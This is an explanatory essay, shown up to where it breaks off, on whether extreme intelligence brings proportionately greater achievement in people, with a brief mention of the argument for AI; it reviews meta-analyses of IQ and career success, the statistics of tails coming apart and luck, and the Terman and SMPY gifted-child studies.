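# Whether Extreme Intelligence Brings Proportionate Achievement, in People and in AI

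## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists have given intelligence tests to large groups of people since the early twentieth century, and some have traced the same people decades later. Those with higher scores had, on average, more schooling, more prestigious jobs and higher pay. Presidents, chief executives and billionaires tend to be intelligent, but they are seldom the top scorers of their generation.

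Writers draw conflicting lessons from this, partly because they run separate questions together. Does more ability keep raising a person's chances, however much of it that person already has? Economists put this in terms of returns to ability, meaning how much an outcome rises for each added unit of ability, and they speak of diminishing returns when each further unit adds less. Whether the people at the top are the ablest is a different matter, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that anyone in the ablest 1 per cent has ten times other people's chance of becoming a chief executive. Everyone else outnumbers that group by 99 to 1, so its members would still hold only about 9 per cent of the posts. Ability would pay off handsomely, and more than nine chief executives in ten would come from outside the ablest group. (Statisticians have a related result, "tails coming apart", for the way the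 highest scorer on one trait is seldom the highest on another.)

Whether either answer bears on artificial intelligence is a further question. Some writers think it does. They argue that the most intelligent people do not run the world, and that past a certain level extra intelligence seems to add little to what a person achieves. Money, allies, drive, luck and the slow pace of events limit clever people, and they would limit a clever machine too. In their view, AI systems far more intelligent than any human would therefore gain much less from their intelligence than people who fear them expect.

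### Scores and how to read them

In this literature, "intelligence", "cognitive ability" and "general mental ability" all refer to what tests of reasoning, verbal, numerical and spatial skill measure in common. *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, the sociologist Tarmo Strenze's 2015 dissertation, describes intelligence as a potential to think, comprehend and learn, as distinct from what a person has already learned. The main evidence for a single general ability is that people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on the others. The psychologist John Carroll found this pattern throughout 460 sets of test data. Critics reply that a safe and stimulating upbringing could produce the same pattern. On either view, the term leaves out many things that make people effective, such as persistence or a talent for getting on with others.

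Test makers convert the number of correct answers into a scale on which the average person scores 100. The standard deviation (SD) is the unit of distance from that average, and on an IQ scale one SD is 15 points, so a person two SDs above average has an IQ of 130. A percentile gives the share of people who score lower. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the numbers thin out very quickly towards the top:

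| Distance above average | IQ | Percentile | People at or above this score | Expected number in a sample of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 115 | 84th | 1 in 6 | 317 |
| 2 SD | 130 | 98th | 1 in 44 | 45 |
| 3 SD | 145 | 99.9th | 1 in 741 | 3 |
| 4 SD | 160 | 99.997th | 1 in 31,600 | fewer than 1 |

Nordic armies, whose records supply some of the best evidence on ability and careers, use a coarser scale called the stanine, which runs from 1 to 9 with 5 in the middle. Each score from 2 to 8 covers half an SD. A 9 covers everyone above about IQ 126, roughly 4 per cent of the population. Out of 50,000 conscripts, about 2,000 would get a 9, and about 67 of those would be above IQ 145. A researcher who has only the stanines cannot tell those 67 from the rest.

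A correlation measures how closely two measurements go together, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). It is negative when one falls as the other rises. If ability and income correlate at .20, people one SD above average in ability are on average a fifth of an SD above average in income. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with variation in the other, which is 4 per cent in this example. Strenze follows the convention that correlations under .30 are small and those over .50 are large. Many well-established findings in psychology lie between .20 and .30.

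### Why extreme scores are hard to measure

To find out whether people with an IQ of 160 achieve more than people with an IQ of 140, researchers first have to tell the two groups apart, and ordinary tests do this badly. Test makers write most questions for people near the middle, because most people score there. If only three or four questions on a forty-question test would be hard for anyone above IQ 135, one careless mistake could move such a person's score by several points. Someone who answers everything correctly has shown only that their ability lies somewhere above the test's ceiling.

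The small number of very high scorers also makes their scores hard to calibrate. To say that a certain number of correct answers corresponds to IQ 145, a test maker has to find out how rare that result is by testing a norming sample meant to represent the population. A sample of 2,000 would contain about three people at or above 145 and most likely nobody at 160. Scores in that range come mainly from extending the bell curve beyond the people tested.

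Chance inflates high scores too. When people take the same test twice, some months apart, their two results correlate at about .83, an average that Strenze took from an earlier review. At that correlation, people who scored 145 the first time would average about 137 the second time. Many more people have an ability near 137 than near 145, so those near 137 who had a good day make up a large part of the people who score 145. A study that selects people by one extreme result therefore includes many whose ability is a little less extreme than their scores.

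### What counts as achievement

The most common measures of achievement are schooling, occupation and income. Researchers record schooling as years of full-time education or the highest level completed. They rank occupations by status or prestige, using published scales. They measure income as personal earnings, often on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from $20,000 to $40,000 counts as much as a rise from $200,000 to $400,000. Studies of exceptional people also use patents, scientific publications, political or corporate office, and eminence, which means recognition by biographers, peers or the compilers of reference works.

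These measures behave differently near the top. Schooling stops at the doctorate, so it cannot separate a competent scientist from a great one. Occupational scales usually give all physicians the same status score. Income has no ceiling, but a few very high earners can dominate an average. Most people have no patents or publications, so these counts are informative only about a small minority, and norms differ greatly between fields. Studies that begin with eminent people miss equally able people who went unnoticed. A finding that greater ability stops bringing greater achievement on one of these measures may therefore reflect the measure more than the people.

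### Ability and schooling, occupation and income

The best-known estimates for the whole population come from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that Strenze published in 2007 and reprinted in the dissertation. He included only longitudinal studies with Western samples that tested ability at least three years before measuring success. That left 65 samples with data on intelligence, mostly American. Because measurement errors make correlations look weaker than they are, he adjusted each one upwards to allow for unreliable tests and for mistakes in people's reports of their own schooling and pay.

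| Outcome | Intelligence, before adjustment | Intelligence, adjusted | Intelligence, best studies, adjusted | Parents' social position, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | .48 | .56 | .56 | .55 |
| Occupation | .36 | .43 | .45 | .38 |
| Income | .16 | .20 | .23 | .18 |

The "best studies" tested people before the age of 19 and measured their success after 29. The correlation between test scores and income depends a good deal on the age at which income is measured. The adjusted correlation was .01 among people in their early twenties, when future doctors are still students and their classmates may already earn a wage. It reached .31 in the late thirties and was about .24 after that. The income correlations also varied widely between samples, with a plausible range from about zero to .40.

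Someone at the 98th percentile of ability is two SDs above average. Using the correlations from the best studies, and assuming that ability and all three outcomes follow bell curves, we would expect that person to be at about the 87th percentile in education, the 82nd in occupation and the 68th in income. This is a sizeable advantage but far from a guarantee. The calculation also assumes that each step in ability brings the same gain everywhere on the scale. We cannot confirm this for the very able from Strenze's data, because he deliberately left out studies limited to college students, one employer, one occupation or the gifted, including the psychologist Lewis Terman's study of children with IQs above 135.

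He had a sound technical reason, which psychologists call restriction of range. When everyone in a sample scores between 135 and 150, ability varies little compared with other factors, so the correlation shrinks even if each IQ point has the same effect as in a wider sample. The exclusions make his averages a fair description of the general population, but they also let people near the middle of the scale largely determine the result.

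A correlation also does not prove that intelligence produced the success. Strenze sets out three possible explanations. Intelligent people may do better because they are better at solving problems in daily life and at work. Well-off, educated parents may help their children both to score well and to succeed. Or the scores themselves may help people succeed, because colleges and employers use tests to select people.

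Children's test scores predicted their later success about as well as their parents' social position did, and slightly better in most comparisons. If family background fully explained the link between intelligence and success, parents' position should be the stronger predictor. For occupation, the difference was statistically significant in seven of fourteen samples, and all seven favoured intelligence. For income, it was significant in only five of twelve samples, and three of those favoured parents' position. Intelligence also still predicts success in studies that hold parental education, occupation and income constant, and family background still predicts it when researchers hold intelligence constant. Strenze concludes that both have effects of their own, which is reasonable, although such studies can adjust only for influences that researchers measured. He found only one published statistical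 study of the selecting effect of the tests themselves.

### Ability and performance on the job

Getting a job is different from doing it well, and estimates of how strongly general ability predicts the second have fallen sharply. For many years psychologists who advise employers quoted a correlation of .51 between general ability and job performance, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) traced this figure to a large set of studies by the US Employment Service, which gave workers an aptitude test and collected ratings from their supervisors. In jobs of medium complexity the observed correlation was .28. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and adjusting for this raised the correlation to .36. Adjusting for restriction of range raised it by a further 42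 per cent, to .51.

Sackett and his co-authors rejected the last step. That step depends on the assumption that employers had hired from the upper part of the applicant pool, so that the workers in the studies varied much less in ability than the applicants had. Hunter had estimated that the applicants' scores were spread one and a half times as widely as the workers'. But employers had not used this test to hire anyone, and most of the workers took it when they were already in the job. Another hiring method, such as an interview, would have narrowed the range of ability only to the extent that it correlated with ability. To narrow it as much as Hunter supposed, the method would have needed a correlation of .80 or more, and the highest that Sackett and his colleagues could find were around .50. At that level the proper adjustment is usually below 10 per cent. They dropped the adjustment,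 added studies of other jobs and studies from Europe and Britain, and arrived at an estimate of .31. They also admitted that they had used the old corrections in their own research and taught them to their students.

A later meta-analysis, *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), uses only studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The observed correlation was .16 and the corrected one .22. On the corrected figure, differences in ability would account for about 5 per cent of the variation in rated performance, compared with 26 per cent on the old figure.

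Some researchers do not accept the revision. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*, dispute the case for leaving out the range adjustment in studies of existing staff. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, support the continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024) offer a possible reason for the decline in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*. They compared 649 correlations from four periods and found that the share of differences in performance associated with ability had dropped from as much as 42.3 per cent, in the older corrected figures, to 2.6 per cent. They attribute the drop to education. Employers increasingly ask for a degree as a stand-in for ability, so applicants for a given job are now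 more alike than they once were. If Steel and Fariborzi are right, ability can be weakly correlated with performance among colleagues and still be much more strongly correlated with the kind of job a person holds, as Strenze found, because schools and employers have already done much of the sorting by ability before supervisors rate anyone's performance.

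## What statistics predicts about people at the extremes

People near the middle of the scale largely determine correlations such as Strenze's, so predicting outcomes at the extremes requires an assumption about the shape of the data. The usual assumption is that ability and outcome are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve, the average outcome rises in a straight line with ability, and people scatter equally widely around that line at every level of ability. This rules out a plateau, because each extra SD of ability brings the same average gain. A pattern in real data that also appears under this assumption therefore cannot be evidence that extra intelligence stops improving outcomes.

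### Steady returns and a moderately able elite

Suppose we measure ability and outcome in standard deviations (SDs) from the average and call the correlation between them r. People whose ability is x have an average outcome of r·x, and their individual outcomes scatter around that average with an SD of √(1−r²). If r is 0.4, which is a little below Strenze's adjusted figure for occupation and well above his figure for income, that SD is about 0.92, so outcomes vary almost as widely among people of identical ability as they do in the whole population.

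Someone at +4 SD in ability (IQ 160) can expect an outcome of +1.6 SD, around the 95th percentile. The chance of an outcome above +3 SD, which about one person in 741 achieves, keeps climbing steeply well beyond IQ 130. It is 0.05 per cent for someone of average ability, 0.8 per cent at +2 SD (IQ 130) and roughly 6 per cent at +4 SD.

The people who pass the bar are nevertheless mostly not in the highest ability groups. In a population of a million, the same model gives these numbers:

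| Ability | People | Number passing +3 SD in outcome | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below IQ 115 | 841,000 | about 500 | 0.06% |
| IQ 115 to 130 | 136,000 | about 550 | 0.4% |
| IQ 130 to 145 | 21,400 | about 260 | 1.2% |
| Above IQ 145 | 1,350 | about 45 | 3.4% |

More than three-quarters of the high achievers have IQs below 130, although a person with an IQ above 145 is more than fifty times as likely to be a high achiever as a person with an IQ below 115.

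The formula can also predict ability from outcome. The top 1 per cent by outcome average about +2.67 SD on the outcome scale, so their average ability is 0.4 × 2.67, or +1.07 SD, which is IQ 116. The single highest achiever in a million people would be at about +4.9 SD in outcome and, on average, +1.9 SD in ability, or IQ 129. With r = 0.23, Strenze's best estimate for income, the two figures drop to IQ 109 and IQ 117. Steady returns to ability would therefore produce an elite that is clever but not astonishingly clever, so the existence of such an elite is not evidence of a plateau.

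### How a chart's axis bends the line

Researchers often rank people by income, divide them into a hundred equal groups and plot the average ability of each group. Under the normal model, average ability at percentile p is r·Φ⁻¹(p) SDs from the mean, where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into SDs from the mean. The curve is steeper toward both ends because percentiles crowd together in the middle of a bell curve and spread out at its ends. With r = 0.4, average IQ rises by 1.5 points between the 50th and 60th income percentiles, and by 6.6 points between the 89th and the 99th. It reaches 114 at the 99th percentile and 118.5 at the 99.9th. The steep rise near the top could be mistaken for increasing returns to ability, but returns are constant throughout the model.

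Plotting average ability against income in dollars flattens the curve instead. If the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, which is roughly true of most earners, average ability rises by the same amount each time income doubles. The step from $50,000 to $100,000 then brings as much extra ability as the step from $500,000 to $1 million, but the second step is ten times as long on a dollar axis, so the curve looks almost flat there. A blog post, Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, reproduces charts of Swedish men's test scores against both kronor and percentiles. The normal model predicts that the curve will level off against kronor and steepen against percentiles. If it levels off against percentiles too, something other than steady returns is affecting its shape.

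### Why the tails come apart

Gregory Lewis's 2014 essay *Why the tails come apart* gives the best-known informal explanation of these patterns. It starts with examples from sport. The average player in the NBA, the top American basketball league, is 6 feet 7 inches tall, and many thousands of taller American men do not play in it. The tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time.

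One possible reason for this divergence is that too much of a useful trait can be harmful. Great height may make a player less agile, and a very high IQ might increase the risk of mental illness. Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common but doubts they explain every case, because the same divergence appears almost everywhere. For example, the tallest people are not the heaviest.

His general explanation uses a chart with ability along the bottom, outcome up the side, and one dot for each person. The dots form a tilted oval, which is narrower when the correlation is closer. The oval is rounded at the top right, so the highest dots lie some way to the left of the ablest person's dot, which is the one furthest to the right. If the data are jointly normal, the oval's rightmost point is exactly r times as far above the centre as it is to the right of it, which is the formula r·x.

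To explain why the oval has this shape, Lewis imagines that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which count equally and are unrelated to each other. If ten people are at +4 SD in intelligence, Lewis estimates that around 500 are at +3 SD. The most conscientious of the ten would be at about +1.5 SD in conscientiousness on average, and the most conscientious of the 500 at about +3.0. Adding the two traits together, the richest person in the +4 SD group scores about 5.5 and the richest in the +3 SD group about 6.0. The +4 SD group is still richer on average, by a full point, but it has fewer chances of including someone who is also exceptionally conscientious.

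Lewis's geometric version represents the trait and the outcome as two arrows with an angle between them. The expected outcome is a person's distance along the trait arrow multiplied by the cosine of the angle. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so a person at +4 SD on the trait can expect +2 SD on the outcome. Lewis mistakes the cosine for R-squared, the share of variation explained, and concludes that the trait accounts for half the variation. The cosine is the correlation, so the trait accounts for a quarter. If the trait did account for half the variation, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.71, and someone at +4 SD could expect about +2.8 SD.

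The trait is still a useful guide. As Lewis points out, if we know only the heights of two men, we should bet that the one who is 6 feet 11 is better at basketball than the one who is 6 feet 4. Likewise, when choosing people by test score, the highest scorer is the best single bet, though someone else will probably perform best.

### Comparisons within a select group

Many popular claims that ability stops mattering come from comparing people who are all able or all successful. *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, an article in the *Journal of Expertise*, collects several. Malcolm Gladwell wrote in *Outliers* (2008) that IQ points beyond about 120 seem to bring no measurable advantage in the real world, and Anders Ericsson and Robert Pool wrote in 2016 that IQ and productivity are uncorrelated among scientists.

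Under the normal model, a correlation of 0.4 in the whole population would shrink to about 0.17 among people above IQ 120 and about 0.15 among people above IQ 130, even if the underlying relationship were the same at every level. Strenze left out studies of the gifted because of this effect, called restriction of range. A study of a few dozen people in these ranges could easily find no correlation.

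Studying only successful people distorts the picture further. In Lewis's imaginary world, about one person in 430 has intelligence and conscientiousness scores that add up to more than 4. The two traits are unrelated in the population, but they correlate at about −.86 in this elite, because anyone who is weak in one must be strong in the other to get in. The correlation between intelligence and wealth falls from .71 in the population to about .27 in the elite. Someone who studied only the elite might conclude that intelligence hardly matters and that clever people are lazy, but neither is true of the population.

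### The limit, and when it does not apply

Masaaki Sibuya, a Japanese statistician, proved in 1960 that for jointly normal measures the overlap between the extremes eventually vanishes. Take the top 10 per cent on each measure, then the top 1 per cent, and so on. Unless the correlation is perfect, the share of the top group on one measure that is also in the top group on the other falls towards zero. With r = 0.4 the figures are:

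| Size of top group on each measure | Share of the ablest group also in the top group for outcome | Share if ability made no difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 10% | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 1% | 8.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 29 |
| 1 in a million | 0.13% | 0.0001% | about 1,300 |

The ablest person in a million is very unlikely to be the highest achiever in that million, but the chance is more than a thousand times what it would be if ability were irrelevant. Writers who discount extreme ability because the overlap between the ablest people and the highest achievers shrinks toward zero at the extremes usually leave out this comparison.

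Sibuya's result depends on joint normality, which rescaling the data can't guarantee. Test makers can force IQ scores into a bell curve, and a researcher can do the same to incomes by ranking them, but the two together may still depart from joint normality at the extremes. Statisticians call one such departure tail dependence. Share prices in different industries show it when they move largely separately on ordinary days but fall together in a crash, because one rare and powerful cause acts on all of them. In a standard model of tail dependence, the bivariate t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and with the correlation still at 0.4, the overlap between the two top groups approaches about 26 per cent as the groups shrink.

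In human careers, one success can make the next one easier. Arnold Schwarzenegger's bodybuilding titles helped him get into films, and his film career helped him become governor of California. If people's separate achievements were independent, hardly anyone would reach the top in three fields. Great ability could start a similar chain, in which an early prize leads to a place in a leading laboratory, and then to funding and better colleagues. Ability and achievement would then be more closely linked at the top than the normal model predicts. But a lucky break can start such a chain just as well, and the link is then weaker than the model predicts.

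### When the top performers are less able than those just below them

Under the normal model, average ability keeps rising with achievement, even at the extremes. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that average ability can instead peak and then fall. They built two mathematical models, one of self-reinforcing success and one of noise (random variation in performance).

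The Doctor Will See You Now, a health news site, describes a simulation of the self-reinforcing model. Five million simulated players each went through 50 rounds, and each success or failure made the same result more likely in the next round. Each player had a skill level and a dependence level, which set how much one round affected the next. Average skill was highest among players with about 40 successes and declined as the number of successes rose to 50.

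A short calculation helps to explain the decline. A highly skilled player who has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding in each round, whatever happened before, has about one chance in 70,000 of succeeding in all 50. A player of middling skill whose every round repeats the one before has one chance in two, because the first round decides the rest. A perfect record therefore mostly picks out players whose results depend heavily on their earlier rounds, and skill matters little for those players. The highly skilled player would average 40 successes.

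Oikofuge explains the result partly by the fact that moderately skilled players greatly outnumber highly skilled ones, so the lucky ones among them fill most of the top places. The decline in the simulation also requires some players' luck to compound much more than others' does. The difference in numbers can't produce the decline alone, because the moderately able also outnumber the very able in the normal model, where average ability never stops rising.

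Noise can produce a similar decline if its distribution has a long tail. With an ordinary bell curve, a value above +3 has only about a 2 per cent chance of exceeding +4. With a long-tailed distribution, a value that has passed a very high mark is almost certain to pass a slightly higher one. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, worked out the consequences for a population in which half the members have skill 1, half have skill 0, and performance is skill plus luck. The table uses their formula to show the share of high-skill members among those who perform above a certain mark, both when luck follows a standard bell curve and when it follows a long-tailed Cauchy distribution.

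| Performance above | High-skill share, bell-curve luck | High-skill share, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% |

They proved that the share returns to one half, as if performance carried no information about skill, if and only if luck is long-tailed. Even then it never drops below one half. In this model the very top performers are less skilled on average than the people just below them, but never less skilled than the population as a whole.

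It also matters whether luck lasts. The same paper simulates 50 firms and replaces the worst-performing tenth with new ones each period. When each firm keeps its initial long-tailed luck, firms that have survived for 100 periods are less likely to be highly skilled than firms that have survived for 20. When every firm gets fresh luck each period, skill among the survivors rises steadily, whatever the distribution of luck. Repeated trials therefore sort people by skill when luck is independent each time, but not when one piece of luck, such as an inheritance, lasts for decades.

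Some organisations have good reason to give early luck a lasting effect. In *Selecting the Best*, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026) analysed a contest in which an organisation wants to pick the abler of two people from rough measures of their performance. The best design favours whoever does well early, even when noise is much larger than the difference in ability. Under mild conditions on the noise, early luck then affects the outcome more than late luck. An employer who gives promising beginners the best opportunities may be choosing sensibly while weakening the link between final success and ability.

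Risk-taking also weakens the link between extreme results and ability. If one person's results average +1 with an SD of 1, and another's average 0 with an SD of 2, the first is better on average, but the second is nearly 200 times as likely to produce a result above +5. *A normative theory of luck*, a review of models of this type, traces the idea to the organisation theorist James March, who argued in 1991 that winners under intense competition may owe their place to excessive risk-taking. According to the review, expected merit levels off at the top in March's model but can fall in Denrell and Liu's. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found a related effect in forecasting. Correctly predicting a rare hit can be a sign of poor judgement, because people who habitually make wild predictions will sometimes be right about events that careful forecasters rate as unlikely.

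The decline can also come in the middle of the range instead of at the very top. Denrell and Liu's later paper, *When reinforcing processes generate an outcome-quality dip* (2021), models equally priced products that buyers choose partly for quality and partly for past popularity. When popularity strongly reinforces itself, products of medium popularity can be worse than less popular ones. So a curve of ability against success could dip in the middle, fall at the top or do neither, depending on how luck accumulates.

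### Whether real success has a long tail

These models apply to human achievement only if luck has the distribution they require. Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) argue that intelligence and effort follow bell curves, so nobody has an IQ of 1,000 or works a billion times more hours than anyone else. They also see growing evidence that chance plays a fundamental part in success and failure.

Test makers scale IQ scores to follow a bell curve, so we cannot infer from the shape of the scale how large the differences in underlying ability are. Incomes can be very unequal without long-tailed luck. If ability and luck both follow bell curves and add up to determine the logarithm of income, incomes will be highly unequal and average ability will still rise with every step up the income ranking. Researchers also disagree about how unequal performance itself is. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2013),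 in *The Role of Measurement Characteristics in Observed Departures from Normality*, responded to a claim that job performance is highly skewed by arguing that the extreme skew may come from how researchers had measured it.

Average ability at each income rank, unlike the shape of the income distribution, can show whether returns to ability stay steady or luck dominates at the top. If returns are steady and IQ correlates with income at r = 0.4, average IQ should rise from 108 at the 90th income percentile to 114 at the 99th and 118.5 at the 99.9th. If luck is strong, lasting and long-tailed, average IQ should stop rising at some income rank and then fall. Testing these predictions requires ability scores for thousands of high earners, which only a few countries' records can supply.

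## Gifted children followed into adulthood

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by starting with very able children instead of high earners and following them into adulthood, so that those who later do badly stay in the sample. Two large American studies have done this. Lewis Terman began one at Stanford University in 1921, and the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) began in 1971.

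### Terman's search

Terman had adapted the French Binet intelligence test for American schools. At the time, many people thought that precocious children grew up sickly, odd or stupid. To check this, he set out to find a thousand or more Californian children in the top 1 per cent for ability. He could not afford to test everyone, so teachers in the main search named the three brightest children in their class, the youngest child, and the brightest child of the previous year (Terman and Oden, *The Gifted Child Grows Up*, 1947). Assistants gave most of these children a group test, then the most promising an individual one. The standard for entry was an IQ of 140, though some children got in with scores between 135 and 139.

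To see how many they were missing, the researchers tested every pupil in three schools. Using the teachers' lists, they had found nearly 90 per cent of the children who qualified. Terman and Oden suspected that the children they had missed were quieter in class or had less impressive schoolwork. The youngest child in a class was slightly more likely to qualify than the one the teacher thought brightest.

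This search produced 661 children from a school population of about 160,000. Terman added others less systematically, including high-school pupils who had done well on a group test and siblings of children already in the study, until he had 1,528. Four-fifths of the fathers in the main group worked in business or the professions, and the parents had on average four or five more years of schooling than other Americans of their generation, so the children were not a cross-section of California.

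Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000) reports that the children did well as adults. Two-thirds earned a bachelor's degree, ten times the national rate for their generation, and the group included 97 PhDs, 57 medical doctors and 92 lawyers. In 1954 the median salary of the men in white-collar jobs was $10,556, compared with about $5,800 for white-collar men nationally. But they divorced, became alcoholics and killed themselves at about the national rate.

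Terman and Oden also compared the most successful of the men with the least successful. In an article in Nautilus, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton points out that the childhood IQs of the two groups did not differ substantially. Restriction of range would keep the difference small even if IQ still mattered above 135 or 140. Under the normal model with a correlation of 0.4, the most successful fifth of men with IQs above 140 would average less than two IQ points more than the least successful fifth.

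### The missed Nobel laureates and other criticisms

The best-known criticism of Terman is that his study missed two future Nobel laureates. According to Stanford Magazine, his team tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys and admitted neither. Shockley shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1956, and Alvarez won it in 1968. None of the 1,528 participants won a Nobel or a Pulitzer.

David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reply in *Intellectual Precocity* (2021) that such prizes are too rare to be a fair test. They direct SMPY, so they have a stake in the matter, but the arithmetic supports them. Terman's main search admitted about 0.4 per cent of the children it covered. Even if each child who qualified had been fifty times as likely to win a Nobel Prize as each child who didn't, the children who didn't qualify would still have produced about 83 per cent of the winners, because there were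 so many more of them. If the school population had contained two future winners, there would have been a 69 per cent chance that Terman missed both. The story shows that a childhood IQ test can't identify individual future laureates, but it is compatible with a very strong link between IQ and winning.

Terman's involvement in his subjects' lives is a more serious problem. He wrote letters of recommendation that mentioned the study, and he helped several participants get into Stanford and other universities. He also wrote to the juvenile authorities in Los Angeles about Edward Dmytryk, a 14-year-old who had run away from a violent father, and the boy went to a good foster home. Dmytryk later directed *The Caine Mutiny*. Albert Hastorf, who later ran the project, told Stanford Magazine that this kind of help was what a mentor would give, "but it's bad science." About a quarter of the men and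 almost a third of the women said that being in the study had changed their lives.

Terman also enrolled his own two children. He compared the group with unselected schoolchildren in the 1920s, but he had no group of adults with similar backgrounds and lower scores. We therefore cannot tell how much of the salary gap came from ability and how much from educated parents, ambitious homes or Terman's letters. He was also a eugenicist who campaigned for the forced sterilisation of people with low scores. Some scholars would discard his data because of this, which Warne (2018) considers an oversimplification.

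### Giving the SAT to twelve-year-olds

The most able children all score near the top of a test written for their own school year, so it can't rank them. Julian Stanley, the psychologist who launched SMPY, instead gave children of about 12 the SAT, an American college entrance exam written for 17- and 18-year-olds. Its mathematical and verbal sections are each scored from 200 to 800. A typical 12-year-old would find most of the questions too hard, so the test can rank exceptional ones.

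Lubinski and Benbow give the cutoffs that applied before the SAT's scale changed in the 1990s. A child who scored 500 in mathematics by age 13 was in the top 1 in 200 for that age, and a child who scored 700 was in the top 1 in 10,000. The SAT therefore spread over 200 points children whom an ordinary test would have lumped together. If they had waited until 17, nearly all of them would have scored at or near the maximum. On an IQ scale, the top 1 per cent starts at about 135 and the top 1 in 10,000 at about 156. That gap is as wide as the one between an average person and someone in the top 10 per cent.

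Lubinski and Benbow argue that earlier writers who saw no benefit in ability beyond a certain level had used studies that could not have detected one. They say a study needs a test hard enough to distinguish among the most able people, a large sample, several measures of rare achievement, and enough years for people to develop expertise. It needs several measures because one very able person may write novels and another may design circuits, and a researcher who counted only patents would classify the novelist as a failure.

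### Outcomes inside the top 1 per cent

Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, followed 1,243 boys and 732 girls from the top 1 per cent in ability for 20 years. Differences in ability among them at age 13 predicted who would earn a doctorate, have a high income, hold a patent or get tenure at one of the top 50 American universities.

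Lubinski and Benbow present a similar analysis of over 2,300 SMPY participants, divided into four equal groups by total SAT score. More than 25 years after the test, the top quarter were much more likely than the bottom quarter to have achieved something rare, such as a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the national top 5 per cent. The bottom quarter still did far better than the general population. Ability therefore still made a difference within a group that most schools would treat as uniformly gifted.

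The project has also reported separately on people at different levels of ability. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people who were in the top 1 per cent for mathematical reasoning as children in the 1970s. About four decades later they had 681 patents, 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles between them. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) follows 320 people who scored at least 700 in mathematics or 630 in verbal reasoning before age 13, placing them in the top 1 in 10,000 on at least one of the two. In *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, Makel and colleagues (2016) checked whether these 320 were typical by studying 259 equally able people from a separate talent search at Duke University.

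| Outcome | General US population | SMPY top 1% (1,650 people, aged about 50) | SMPY top 1 in 10,000 (320 people, aged 38) | Duke top 1 in 10,000 (259 people, aged about 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, including law and medicine | about 2% | about 33% | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a major research university | a small fraction of 2% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one patent | about 1% | 8% | 15% | 9% |
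| At least one book | under 1% | 3% | 3% | 2% |

All three groups far exceeded the general population, but some of the population figures are rough. For books, the researchers divided the number published in the United States over ten years by the total population. This method treats every book as if it had a different author and includes children too young to write one.

The larger group was also prosperous. Median annual income was about $140,000 for the men and $80,000 for the women. Among all Americans aged 45 to 54, the medians were $43,000 for men and $25,000 for women.

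Comparing the top 1 per cent with the top 1 in 10,000 gives a rough test of whether returns to ability are steady. If ability and education are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, close to Strenze's figures, 21 per cent of the top 1 per cent should earn doctorates and 47 per cent of the top 1 in 10,000. The actual figures are 33 per cent for the first group and either 37 or 44 per cent for the second. (Kell and colleagues use an older, lower figure of 23 per cent for the top 1 per cent, which matches the prediction better.) For patents, a correlation of 0.4 predicts 8.7 per cent for the first group and 21 per cent for the second, and the actual figures are 8 per cent and either 9 or 15 per cent.

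The ablest children did achieve more, but by a smaller margin than the normal model predicts, and the Duke group did only slightly better than the top 1 per cent in tenure and patents. Part of the shortfall arose because the ablest groups were about ten years younger when researchers counted their achievements. Some of their members had also qualified on verbal ability alone, whereas everyone in the larger group had exceptional mathematical ability, which is more useful for inventing things. The data are consistent with steady or somewhat diminishing returns to intelligence, but are hard to reconcile with a complete plateau at IQ 120 or 135.

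Achievement was very uneven even among the 320. One person accounted for 500 of the group's 872 musical productions, and seven people received about three-quarters of its grant money. Job titles ranged from vice president of a Fortune 500 company to gunnery sergeant in the Marines. One participant had advised the US president on national policy. Among those who reported their income at age 33, the median was $80,000, which is comfortable but not exceptional for people with scores this rare.

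### Mathematical and verbal strengths

People who score in the top 1 in 10,000 on one section of the SAT may score very differently on the other. Psychologists call this difference a "tilt". A 12-year-old with 700 in mathematics and 450 in verbal reasoning has the same total as one with 500 in mathematics and 650 in verbal reasoning, but the tilt of their scores is a good guide to the kind of work each will do.

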